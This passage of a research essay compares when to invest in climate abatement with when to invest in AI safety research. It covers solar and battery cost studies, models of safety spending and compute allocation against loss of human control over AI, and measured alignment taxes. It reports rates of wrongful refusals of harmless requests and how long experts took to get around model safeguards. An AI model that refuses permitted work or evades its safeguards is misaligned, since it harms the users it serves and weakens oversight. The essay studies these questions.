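By this classification, research accounts for about 59 per cent of the fall, scale for 22 per cent and learning for 7 per cent. Most of the remainder is a spillover from the chip industry. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers largely used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and they benefited from what chip makers knew about growing and slicing silicon crystals. This part of the progress did not result from climate policy.

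Research contributed about 61 per cent of the fall before 2001. Afterwards, research and scale each contributed a little under half, as a typical factory grew from 13 megawatts of panels a year to 1,000. The totals give little weight to these later years, because nearly 90 per cent of the fall in dollars came before 2001. The percentage falls were closer, at 86 per cent before 2001 and 74 per cent after. If each period were weighted by its percentage fall, research would account for roughly 53 per cent of the total and scale for 32 per cent.

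The line between research and learning is also partly a matter of judgement. Kavlak and colleagues acknowledge that factory experience may have contributed to larger wafers and lower silicon use. If experience accounted for both changes entirely, learning and research would each explain about a third of the fall in costs. An earlier study by Nemet attributed 46 per cent of the fall up to 2001 to larger factories, where Kavlak and colleagues found 8 per cent. But Nemet also found only a limited role for learning-by-doing.

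Savings from scale are weaker evidence for early abatement than savings from accumulated experience. A large factory makes cheap panels because of its present size, so a country that waited could in principle build one later and get the same saving. Savings from scale are still some evidence for acting early, because investors would probably not pay for a 1,000-megawatt factory until smaller ones had shown that customers and suppliers existed.

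Companies did some of the research behind the 59 per cent because they expected to sell more panels, so the figure is not clear evidence for funding laboratories over subsidising panels. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that private companies produced half of the gains from research, roughly in line with their share of research spending. Adding this half to the gains from scale and learning, they estimated that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, contributed about 60 per cent of the cost reduction. If private research had achieved nothing, the estimate would still be about a third.

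Both figures are probably too high, because they count the whole solar market as a result of policy, including panels that customers would have bought without support. They still show why it is not enough to call solar power a success of research, as AE Studio does in its comparison with AI alignment, or of production, as Steinhardt does, because growing sales paid for much of the research, as they do in Gerlagh and colleagues' model.

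The decomposition ends in 2012 and leaves out installation. Dugoua and Moscona credit some of the most dramatic later advances to China's deliberate effort to build a solar industry. They also report that better panels and inverters lowered the cost of installation and permits, so the benefits of research extended beyond the module. But a decomposition only divides up the progress that happened, so it cannot show what panels would cost today if governments had spent the same money in other proportions, or twenty years later.

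### Batteries

The price of lithium-ion cells has fallen by about 97 per cent since they went on sale in 1991. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applied the solar method to cylindrical cells made between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Packing more charge into each cell accounted for 38 per cent of the cost reduction, cheaper cathode materials for 18 per cent, and lower non-material costs for 14 per cent. Public and private research, mostly through advances in chemistry and materials science, accounted for more than half of the reduction, and economies of scale for less.

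Estimates from experience curves vary much more. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) found learning rates from 14 to 30 per cent in published studies. Simple projections from those studies' price data gave dates from 2009 to 2027 for cells reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour.

Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, made the most direct attempt to measure learning in batteries for electric cars. They used annual sales from 2013 to 2020 in 13 countries that bought about 95 per cent of the world's electric cars. Battery suppliers keep their costs secret, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from car prices. They estimated how strongly buyers respond to price, calculated the profit margins that car makers and battery suppliers could charge, and treated the rest of the price as cost.

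Barwick and colleagues also had to separate the effect of experience from that of efficiency. Efficient suppliers sell more, so they have both low costs and a lot of experience, even if experience did nothing to lower their costs. The study therefore used differences in subsidies. A supplier whose batteries happened to go into models sold in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. China created another such difference from 2016 to 2019, when it subsidised only cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers.

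The resulting learning rate was 7.5 per cent, about half the lowest earlier estimate. A revised version by Barwick and colleagues puts it at 9.2 per cent. Even a low rate reduces costs substantially when output grows quickly, since ten doublings at 7.5 per cent cut them by more than half. At the 7.5 per cent rate, suppliers' own experience explained 35.5 per cent of the fall in battery costs from 2013 to 2020, and technological progress across the industry explained another 39.9 per cent. Experience in assembling cars, new battery chemistry, the price of materials and economies of scale explained the rest.

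The 39.9 per cent includes whatever improved for all suppliers at once, and some of that may be research that the growing car market attracted, or methods that suppliers copied from one another. The share that depended on demand could therefore be well above 35.5 per cent. The estimates also depend on the model of pricing, although Barwick and colleagues got similar results from several versions of it.

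In their simulations, even modest learning strengthened the case for subsidies. Without learning, subsidies raised worldwide sales of electric cars by 29.9 per cent over the period. With both subsidies and learning, sales were 170 per cent higher than with neither. This increase is 60 per cent larger than the two separate effects added together, because each additional sale lowered the cost of later cars and so led to more sales. Suppliers received little of the benefit. CATL, the largest Chinese supplier, captured 22 per cent of the total gain from its own additional learning, so it had too little reason to expand early without support.

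The effect of China's restriction on foreign batteries also depended on timing. The restriction helped Chinese suppliers while the learning curve was steep, but it hurt consumers and other countries. In the simulations, applying the same rule from 2021 to 2024 would have caused a net loss for China itself.

### The missing failures

Recent work has not produced an agreed figure for learning. *Meeting Climate Targets under Distortionary Fiscal Policy* (Dobkowitz, April 2026) lists three studies that found substantial effects, including the one by Barwick and colleagues, and two that found smaller ones, including Nemet's on solar panels. The paper itself presents a model of the American economy, not a new estimate of learning. The model includes both research and learning, and in it research tends to flow towards the sector whose workers have more experience. If this is right, a study that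 attributes part of a cost reduction to research may leave out the earlier production that drew researchers in.

Dobkowitz also counted US energy patents from 1950 to 2014 and found that the stock of fossil technology was 25 per cent larger than the green stock in 2010–2014. This gap is much smaller than the twofold and fourfold gaps in the earlier examples of competing research, although a patent count does not measure how well the technologies work. Dugoua and Moscona accept experience curves as a convenient summary of past costs but stress that the curves reduce research, experience, scale and material prices to a single correlation over time.

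A larger gap in the evidence is that researchers mostly study technologies that became cheap. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on each of ten young technologies, and one of them later saves $6 billion while the others save nothing. A study of the successful one will find a return of $6 per dollar spent, but the programme as a whole has lost $4 billion. Neither the solar and battery studies nor the handbook chapter gives the number of subsidised technologies that failed to become cheap, which is needed to calculate the average return on early support.

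The wartime data help show how much this matters, because the armed forces bought what they needed whether or not it was getting cheaper. The 14 per cent learning rate comes mainly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast. Across the 500 or more products with unit cost data, the rate was 4 per cent. The contract prices of ordinary goods such as clothing rose, and Lafond and colleagues left these goods out of the contract-price estimate in the table. They conclude that creating demand is likely to lower costs only for products whose costs have previously fallen with experience.

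That advice is hard to apply to a technology with no record. Dugoua and Moscona cite International Energy Agency projections in which about a third of the emissions cuts on a path to net zero around 2070 come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations in 2020, such as hydrogen-based steelmaking. A government must decide whether to support these technologies before it can know whether their costs will fall like those of solar panels or stay high like those of nuclear power.

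## Models of when to do AI safety research

AI safety research has no price record like that of solar panels. Funders deciding whether to pay for it now or later have had to rely on general arguments and on models in which most of the numbers are judgments.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described five factors that make an hour of work worth more at one time than at another. An existential risk is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

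| Consideration | Meaning | Favours | Relation to induced innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People see distant dangers poorly, so early work may go to the wrong problem | Waiting | Opposed to it, since some work gets easier anyway |
| Course setting | A change of direction is worth more the sooner it happens | Acting early | Avoids path dependence in the wrong direction |
| Self-improvement | Training, better organisation and political influence last a long time | Acting early | The closest match, since early effort makes later work more productive |
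| Growth | Early work can attract more people and money | Acting early | Partial, since it adds later effort without making each hour more productive |
| Serial depth | Some research has to happen in a fixed order | Acting early | None, since a late start is costly even if nothing gets cheaper |

Nearsightedness can waste early work. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn that another danger was more serious, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Better tools and solutions from ordinary AI research are both forms of exogenous progress, which Wigley and colleagues gave as a reason to delay emissions cuts.

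Ord suggested that an hour spent early on recruiting people to the cause could produce a hundred hours of later work, although this growth slows once a movement has reached most of the people who are naturally interested. Serial depth resembles the inertia in Schwoon and Tol's climate model, where rapid change costs more than gradual change. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that starting a couple of years ahead might be enough.

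Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on particular risks until later. Some early technical research would still be useful to find out whether a danger was real, make the field respectable or attract recruits.

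The recommendation depended on how far away the danger seemed. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He expected most of the risk to come 25 to 35 years after 2014. The decade the advice covered is over, and researchers can now study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. Nearsightedness is therefore a weaker reason to postpone technical work than it was in 2014.

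### How the safety tax changes with capability

A technology may need more or less safety work as it becomes more powerful. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes this with a curve showing the safety tax required at each level of capability. The tax is total investment in safety divided by total investment in capability. It is broader than the alignment tax as Leike measured it, because it includes the cost of discovering safe methods as well as using them.

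Some problems have a lasting solution. Fire-resistant materials, for example, can still be used as buildings get much larger. Other problems continue as the technology develops. In computer security, new systems give attackers new ways in. Most problems combine the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still use a little extra capacity in every message.

Cotton-Barratt expects the cost of making a technology safe to rise as the technology develops, reach a peak and then fall to a steady level. A weak technology needs little safety work. As it becomes dangerous, developers have to pay both to find safe methods and to apply them. Once the technology is mature and nothing important is left to discover, they pay only to apply the methods. The cost may peak several times, or it may never exceed its final level if researchers finish the safety research before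 the capability research.

How high the safety tax peaks probably matters most for whether developers can agree to pay it, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the tax stays afterwards. To see why suddenness matters, suppose developers have spent $100 billion on capability and need a safety tax of 10 per cent, or $10 billion. By the time they have spent $120 billion, they need 25 per cent, or $30 billion. They must therefore spend $20 billion more on safety while spending $20 billion more on capability, so half of the new spending has to go to safety even though the tax is only 25 per cent.

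If funders had already paid for $30 billion of useful safety research, developers could continue without this sudden increase. Early research would reduce what developers still had to pay at the peak, though it would not lower the curve, which includes past spending. The saving would be smaller if a new kind of AI made the early work irrelevant. Some of the work may also be impossible to do early because researchers need more capable systems to study.

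For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the required safety tax to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat more capable than the best human experts. Less capable systems have fewer ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time much stronger ones appear, researchers may have worked out how to align them. AI can also change the required tax, raising it if it automates capability research first and lowering it if it automates safety research first.

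Each curve assumes a particular tolerance for risk, and a lower tolerance requires more investment. For a well-understood technology, the curves for different tolerances lie close together. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. In that case, a developer who makes a given investment in safety has little idea how much risk remains.

### A spending plan for one funder

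*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates a yearly budget, which Cotton-Barratt's curves do not give. The budget is for a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers, has set aside for AI risk. The funder wants to maximise the probability of a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can do.

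The funder can save money, pay for safety research or buy influence over AI developers, for example by supporting new laws. With Cook and Corlouer's preferred values, the stock of research R grows according to

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

where x is yearly spending on research. Doubling the spending produces only 23 per cent more new research, and 3 per cent of the existing stock becomes outdated each year. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

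Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The probability of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work helps a lot when preparedness is moderate but little when it is very low or very high. The funder does not know when AGI will arrive and has to choose one plan for all the possible dates.

Under the best plan, the funder usually spent between 5 and 35 per cent of its capital each year, while the movement was spending at most 3 per cent. The table gives approximate averages for 2022 to 2030.

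| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% a year | 15% a year |
| Medium | 30% a year | 12% a year | 10% a year |
| Hard | 35% a year | 8% a year | 5% a year |

The best plan did 39 per cent better than always spending 4 per cent a year if the problem was of medium difficulty and the median arrival date was 2030, but less than 2 per cent better if the problem was hard and the date was 2050.

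The result does not depend on early research making later research cheaper, because in the main version of the model the existing stock of research has no effect on the cost of adding to it. The funder spends early because AGI might arrive before the money is used, and spreads the spending out because spending too much in one year is inefficient. Leaving aside interest and outdated research, the formula implies that spreading the same money over ten years produces five times as much research as spending it all in one. Cook and Corlouer also tried versions in which past research made new research cheaper or more expensive. Both raised the best rate of spending, and Cook and Corlouer left it to later work to explain why this happens when new research becomes more expensive.

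With the S-shaped function, the plan depends on how much money the funder has. A rich funder can quickly reach the steep part of the curve, while a poor one may do better to save until it can. Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion for AI risk, based on an estimated $32.3 billion in the whole movement. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. In their model, a funder with much less money spends more slowly.

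A higher discount rate raises early spending, and slower growth in the funder's capital lowers it. A warning shortly before AGI arrives also raises early spending, which is surprising because the warning gives the funder a use for savings. If the funder can spend 10 per cent of its money in the six months after such a warning, its expected success rises by 36 per cent.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, calculated how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines, then learned that timelines were short, improved their result by 40 per cent by changing their spending plan. The improvement was 20 per cent for a funder who had expected short timelines and learned that they were medium.

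Cook and Corlouer considered their model's greatest weakness to be how it treats outside research. They assumed that safety knowledge comes mainly from the funder's own spending, but universities and companies also produce it. If outsiders would solve most of the problem, the funder's timing hardly matters. The model lets the user set about 40 values, and Cook reported spending as little as five minutes estimating some of them.

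In another model on the EA Forum, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeded 5 per cent a year, even if AGI was likely to arrive soon. In both models, earlier arrival is a reason to spend faster, but their recommended rates differ too much to support a precise figure.

### Dividing computing power between safety and customers

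Safety research needs compute, the computing power of chips, as well as money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies how an AI company should divide its compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. Half the compute goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

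The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the rate at which such a catastrophe may occur at any moment, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. h(F) is the monthly danger from having a system of that capability, while k(F) is the danger from each further step in capability. Slower development means more months of exposure to the first danger but does not change the second. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard from then on.

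Knowledge grows at a monthly rate of

dS/dt = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/s₀)]

where s is the share of compute used for safety research and s₀ is the usual 5 per cent. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns from studying the systems it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Even at the usual share, 18 months of learning lowers the hazard to about 21 per cent of what it would be without any safety knowledge.

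Gan then limits how much service customers can lose under a regulator's policy. In the main comparison, the limit is 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of service. The table shows what the regulator can achieve by moving compute from customers to safety research while capability research continues at full speed.

| Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
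|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until capability reaches 0.3, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps, from more than a third down to 5% | 51.0% |

The last three plans cost customers the same amount. By Gan's formulas, capability reaches 0.3 after about 12 months, so the two-step plan keeps its higher safety share for two thirds of the period. It uses about 5 per cent less safety compute in total than the constant plan but schedules nearly 80 per cent of its safety work in the first year, compared with 43 per cent under the constant plan. Doing safety work earlier lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than five percentage points without using more safety compute.

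### Why early knowledge protects more

Safety knowledge can reduce only the danger that is still to come. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a discovery that halves the remaining hazard would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 50 per cent if it came at the start, but only to about 65 per cent if it came after half the total hazard had passed.

Early safety compute also costs customers less. The company's total compute doubles every six months and its systems improve, so each percentage point taken from customers later costs them more service. Gan combines these effects in an equation for how fast the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute, s/i, changes:

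growth of s/i = 2g − 2(hazard now ÷ hazard still ahead) − G + 2r − q

Here g is the growth rate of safety research productivity, which is how much knowledge a given share of compute produces. G is the growth rate of total compute, r is the discount rate, and q is the growth rate of the quality of the company's services. In the main scenario, g is zero, G is 11.6 per cent a month and r is 0.25 per cent a month. The best ratio therefore falls by at least 10.5 per cent a month, as long as neither share has reached a limit.

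The plan devotes a larger share of compute to safety early on, but total compute grows so quickly that later safety research can still be large. In the twelve-step plan, the safety share falls to 5 per cent when capability reaches 0.5, after about 15 months. The company then has more than five times as much compute as at the start, so 5 per cent of it is not much less than the original third, and by the end of the period it is more.

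### What would reverse the result

Waiting becomes attractive if safety research gets more productive fast enough. Productivity must grow by more than 5.5 per cent a month, nearly doubling every year, for the best safety share to rise relative to the customers' share. This is necessary but not sufficient, because productivity growth must also make up for the danger that passes during the wait and for the rising quality of customer services. By Gan's formulas, the full requirement on the full-speed path is about 7 per cent a month at the start and more than 25 per cent by month 15.

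AI could make safety research more productive, so evidence on how fast this happens matters for deciding when to do it. In Gan's scenario, capability research becomes ten times as productive for the same compute by the end of the period, but the productivity of safety research stays constant. If safety research also became ten times as productive, its growth would exceed 5.5 per cent a month for part of the period. The formulas imply that this would still not reverse the result if the danger followed the same course as in the full-speed scenario.

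The model also favours an early start because it assumes that a 10 per cent safety share produces the same amount of knowledge whether the company has a little compute or eight times as much. If learning instead increased with the square root of total compute, the growth of compute would no longer be a reason to start early. The other reasons would remain, since early knowledge would still protect against more of the remaining danger.

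Gan took the most important inputs from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They include the 18-month period, the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe and a 40 per cent probability under much stricter safety rules. Gan interpreted those rules as a 12-month pause at the start, then set the productivity of safety research so that such a pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The fall from 75 to 51 per cent therefore follows from these judgments and is not an estimate of what safety research can achieve.

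If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 per cent, safety research would be less productive and the twelve-step plan would leave a 58 per cent risk. If the pause lowered it to 30 per cent, the plan would leave 43 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent and the pause cut the hazard by the same proportion, the plan would leave 14 per cent. The case for starting early held under all these assumptions, but the size of the benefit varied a lot.

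In the main scenario, Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because AI that is still under control can then help align its successors. In a version where the danger continues, the probability of catastrophe was 99 per cent with a constant safety share of about 15 per cent.

### Slowing capability research as well

The regulator could also move compute from capability research to safety research. This comes closest to early abatement in climate policy, because it slows the activity that creates the danger. It gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability, but keeps the company at each level for longer. In the main scenario, taking a percentage point of compute from capability research lowers the total hazard by 25 per cent more than taking it from customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth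 as productive as Gan assumes.

Slowing capability research also makes customers wait for better systems. How much they lose depends on how much compute they can use once the takeoff period ends and the company no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can immediately use all the freed compute, their share rises to 95 per cent and they lose a lot with every month of delay. If they can use no more than their original 45 per cent, they lose much less. The break-even share is 63.5 per cent. Above it, taking additional safety compute from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research, and below it the reverse is true.

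With the main service budget, allowing cuts to capability research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point beyond what the twelve-step plan achieved. With six times that budget, and customers able to use all the freed compute, allowing these cuts lowered the risk from 30 to 21 per cent. Customers had so little compute left by then that taking more would have caused a large loss of service. With larger budgets, the best plans made most of their cuts to capability research near the start.

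In Goulder and Mathai's climate model, the option of doing research to lower the cost of abatement is a reason to postpone abatement. In Gan's model, by contrast, slowing capability research early gives safety researchers more time before every later danger, and they continue to learn at half the usual rate even without dedicated compute. Early safety research and an early slowdown in capability research can therefore support each other if safety research is productive enough.

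Gan also tested plans that a regulator has to choose before knowing how safety research works. With the main service budget and a constant safety share, uncertainty about productivity raised the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points if safety research did not also improve capability. Uncertainty about whether it did raised the risk by up to 5.9 points. Safety work that also speeds up capability reduces customers' service less, so a regulator who knew about this effect could require more of it within the same budget.

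Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a more extreme form of early research. A company first uses all its compute for safety, then develops its systems at the normal speed. After a year, its compute has quadrupled, so it can match the original pace of capability research with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, leaving the rest for safety and customers.

In one calculation, the regulator limits the monthly hazard and allows no stage of development to fall more than 12 months behind. Without safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the limit. Even if the company put all its compute into safety research, it would need at least 17 months to learn enough. It could meet both requirements only if safety research was at least 57 per cent as productive as in the main scenario. A plan that began with safety research needed slightly higher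 productivity than this. At that productivity, the plan left an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, and customers lost 13 per cent of five years' services. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard, so a regulator cannot yet know whether such a plan would work.

### Why some growth models put more safety later

Economists who study long-run growth have found reasons for safety's share of research to rise over time. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2011) models scientists as working either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, while an extra year of life becomes more valuable because they can enjoy more during it.

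The result depends on two numbers. One, γ, measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The other, β, is the percentage by which mortality falls when spending on life-saving goods rises by 1 per cent. If

γ > 1 + β

the best share of scientists working on life-saving ideas rises towards 100 per cent. If γ is below 1 + β, the share falls towards zero, because life-saving technology reduces the remaining deaths faster than the value of each life rises.

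Jones estimated that β was at most about 0.29, so γ would have to exceed roughly 1.3. Many studies find higher values, though some do not. Health's share of American research spending has moved in the predicted direction, rising from about 7 per cent in 1960 to 25 per cent in 2007. Jones did not consider this a decisive test, since health research may have grown simply because health care did.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) applied similar reasoning to technologies that might end civilisation. In this model, existential risk first rises with economic growth, then falls as a richer society spends more on safety. Even brief stagnation can lower humanity's long-run chances of survival, because it delays the safer stage. But if growth makes the world dangerous too quickly and research becomes too difficult, the society cannot avoid an eventual catastrophe.

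In a later paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stagnation is dangerous once risky technology exists. Faster technological progress can reduce the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay more for safety. In the 2024 version, they say that acceleration usually increases the total risk only if policy fails badly or if acceleration itself creates danger. AI development may meet either condition.

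The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the driver of risk. According to an EA Forum summary of his argument, the most worrying dangers more plausibly come from technological growth. If so, a richer society's willingness to give up some consumption is not a strong reason to expect those dangers to fall.

Gan's model gives the opposite timing for three reasons. Its limit on lost services gives each unit of service the same weight throughout, whereas in the growth models extra consumption matters less as people get richer. Its danger ends after the takeoff period, so safety knowledge has less danger left to protect against as the period goes on. And a given share of compute produces the same amount of safety knowledge however much compute the company has, but is worth more to customers as total compute grows.

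Changing how the model values services weakens the result. Gan normally values services by their square root, so four times as much service is worth twice as much. If Gan used the logarithm instead, the growth of compute would no longer favour early safety research, and the best timing would depend partly on how the customers' share changed.

The models also cover very different lengths of time. Jones and Aschenbrenner describe societies that become richer over generations, while Gan describes one company over about a year and a half. Society could therefore do best by devoting a rising share of its resources to safety over many decades, even though the AI company in Gan's model, which is in the middle of a takeoff, does best by devoting its largest share to safety at the start.

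## Whether early alignment research has lowered the alignment tax

If the argument for early safety research is right, past alignment research should already have lowered the alignment tax. Developers and academics have measured the tax for several methods since 2021, and measured it again for some methods after improving them. A decline would not prove that alignment research caused it, because AI models were improving quickly for other reasons and the tax might have fallen anyway. Nordhaus raised the same problem with experience curves.

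### Larger models and a cheap method

A language model tends to continue in the style of the text it receives, so one easy way to align it is to show it examples of good behaviour. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations before each request to models built by the AI company Anthropic. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

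On two coding tests, the conversations lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the two largest models, so the tax was negative for those two. On Lambada, a language test, the tax was small for models of every size, and the layout of the questions affected scores much more than the conversations did.

Companies were already building larger models for commercial reasons, so the fall in the alignment tax on coding looks like exogenous progress that would have happened even if researchers had waited.

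Askell and colleagues also lowered the alignment tax in a way that did take research. Their conversations ran to 4,600 words and filled most of the 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models could read at a time. They freed this space by training the models to behave as if the conversations were present. This reduced quality slightly, as people comparing the two versions preferred the one with the full conversations about 53 per cent of the time.

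### The cost of training on human feedback

Stronger methods change the model itself. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and then ranked answers the model had produced. They trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

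The training lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues reversed much of the decline by also training the model on some of the text from GPT-3's original training. The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. In every row but the last, the prompt included a few worked examples before each question.

| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | With original text mixed in |
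|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a story continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, without worked examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

With worked examples, the repair removed the whole loss on two tests and about three quarters of it on the other two. On DROP without examples, it removed only 15 per cent of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues described human feedback as a low-tax technique, which is fair for most of these results but not for DROP without examples.

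The repair roughly doubled the time that the feedback stage took. For the largest model, that stage still used less than 2 per cent of the computing power of GPT-3's original training (60 units compared with 3,640). A simpler remedy, which penalised the model more heavily for moving away from its starting point, did not fix the losses even at 100 times the usual strength.

On requests from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Measured in computing power, as Leike proposed, the performance tax was far below zero on these requests but still positive on translation, so whether there is a tax depends on which tasks a customer cares about.

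### The tax on reasoning models

The tax rose again when developers began to build reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples. They compared DirectRefusal, a set of examples with short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, with SafeChain, a set with longer reasoning.

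Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent. Training with SafeChain cut accuracy only to 56.3 per cent, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful requests. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so nearly all of the alignment tax was lost performance rather than computing costs.

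A year later, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the loss by changing the safety examples, as described in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They suspected that the damage came from training a model to imitate reasoning written by another model or a person, so they asked the model to rewrite the examples in its own words and trained it on the results. Where a rewrite was rambling or included comments on the task, they kept the original wording.

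Both studies used the MATH500 mathematics test and the same source of harmful requests, so the table gives those results. The percentages for harmful answers are the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Model | Safety examples | MATH500 accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | None | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| | DirectRefusal | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| | SafeChain | 87.4% | 30.8% |
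| 7 billion parameters | None | 81.4% | 55.1% |
| | DirectRefusal | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 65.6% | 1.9% |
| | STAR-1 | 54.3% | 17.1% |
| | STAR-1, rewritten | 64.4% | 4.8% |
| | R1-ACT | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| | R1-ACT, rewritten | 59.0% | 39.9% |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples recovered more than three quarters of the accuracy lost in mathematics, while the rate of harmful answers rose by less than one percentage point. The gain was smaller for STAR-1, and its rewritten version did worse on one of the other reasoning tests. These results can be compared within each model but not between the two, because Xie and colleagues limited reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens. A model that produced long responses could fail by running out of tokens, so the smaller model's larger loss may not be due to its size.

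These results are good evidence that research can lower the alignment tax, but weaker evidence that the research has to come early. Xie and colleagues did their work after reasoning models existed and others had measured the problem. Nobody in 2017 could have tested whether a model reasons better after training on its own wording. This supports Ord's reason for leaving some technical work until later, which he called nearsightedness.

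The tax is not a fixed law either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that inevitably follows safety training, and traces the idea to image classifiers that lost accuracy when researchers made them harder to fool. The gains that Askell and colleagues measured in large models contradict the word "inevitably". *SAVeR²* (2026) offers a more careful definition:

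safety tax = reasoning performance before safety training − reasoning performance after it

if the difference is positive, and zero otherwise. This allows for training that costs nothing, but it also records a method that makes the model more capable as having no tax at all. Whether safety research speeds up capabilities depends on exactly those cases.

### Safeguards that check requests and answers

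Companies also run separate models, called classifiers, that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Classifiers don't change the chatbot's abilities, so their alignment tax is the extra computing power they use and the harmless requests they cause to be refused.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that its classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The estimate came from counting the tokens each classifier would read and write in 1,000 real exchanges between users and the chatbot Claude. The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The second version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), added about 1 per cent to the computation and refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Most of the saving came from screening every exchange with a check that uses very little computation and sending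 only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

This is the steepest fall in any measured alignment cost described here, and it took about a year. It resembles the early fall in the cost of a manufactured product, because Anthropic could improve on its first version and paid the computing bill itself.

A lower alignment tax would mean little if protection had become weaker. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives one sign that it had not. The time that experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, or about 40-fold. This figure covers a model's safeguards as a whole, so it cannot be compared with the alignment tax of any one classifier.

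In specialised fields, wrongful refusals can be far more common than 0.05 per cent. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models handled 844 biological sequences, some of them toxins and others harmless.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
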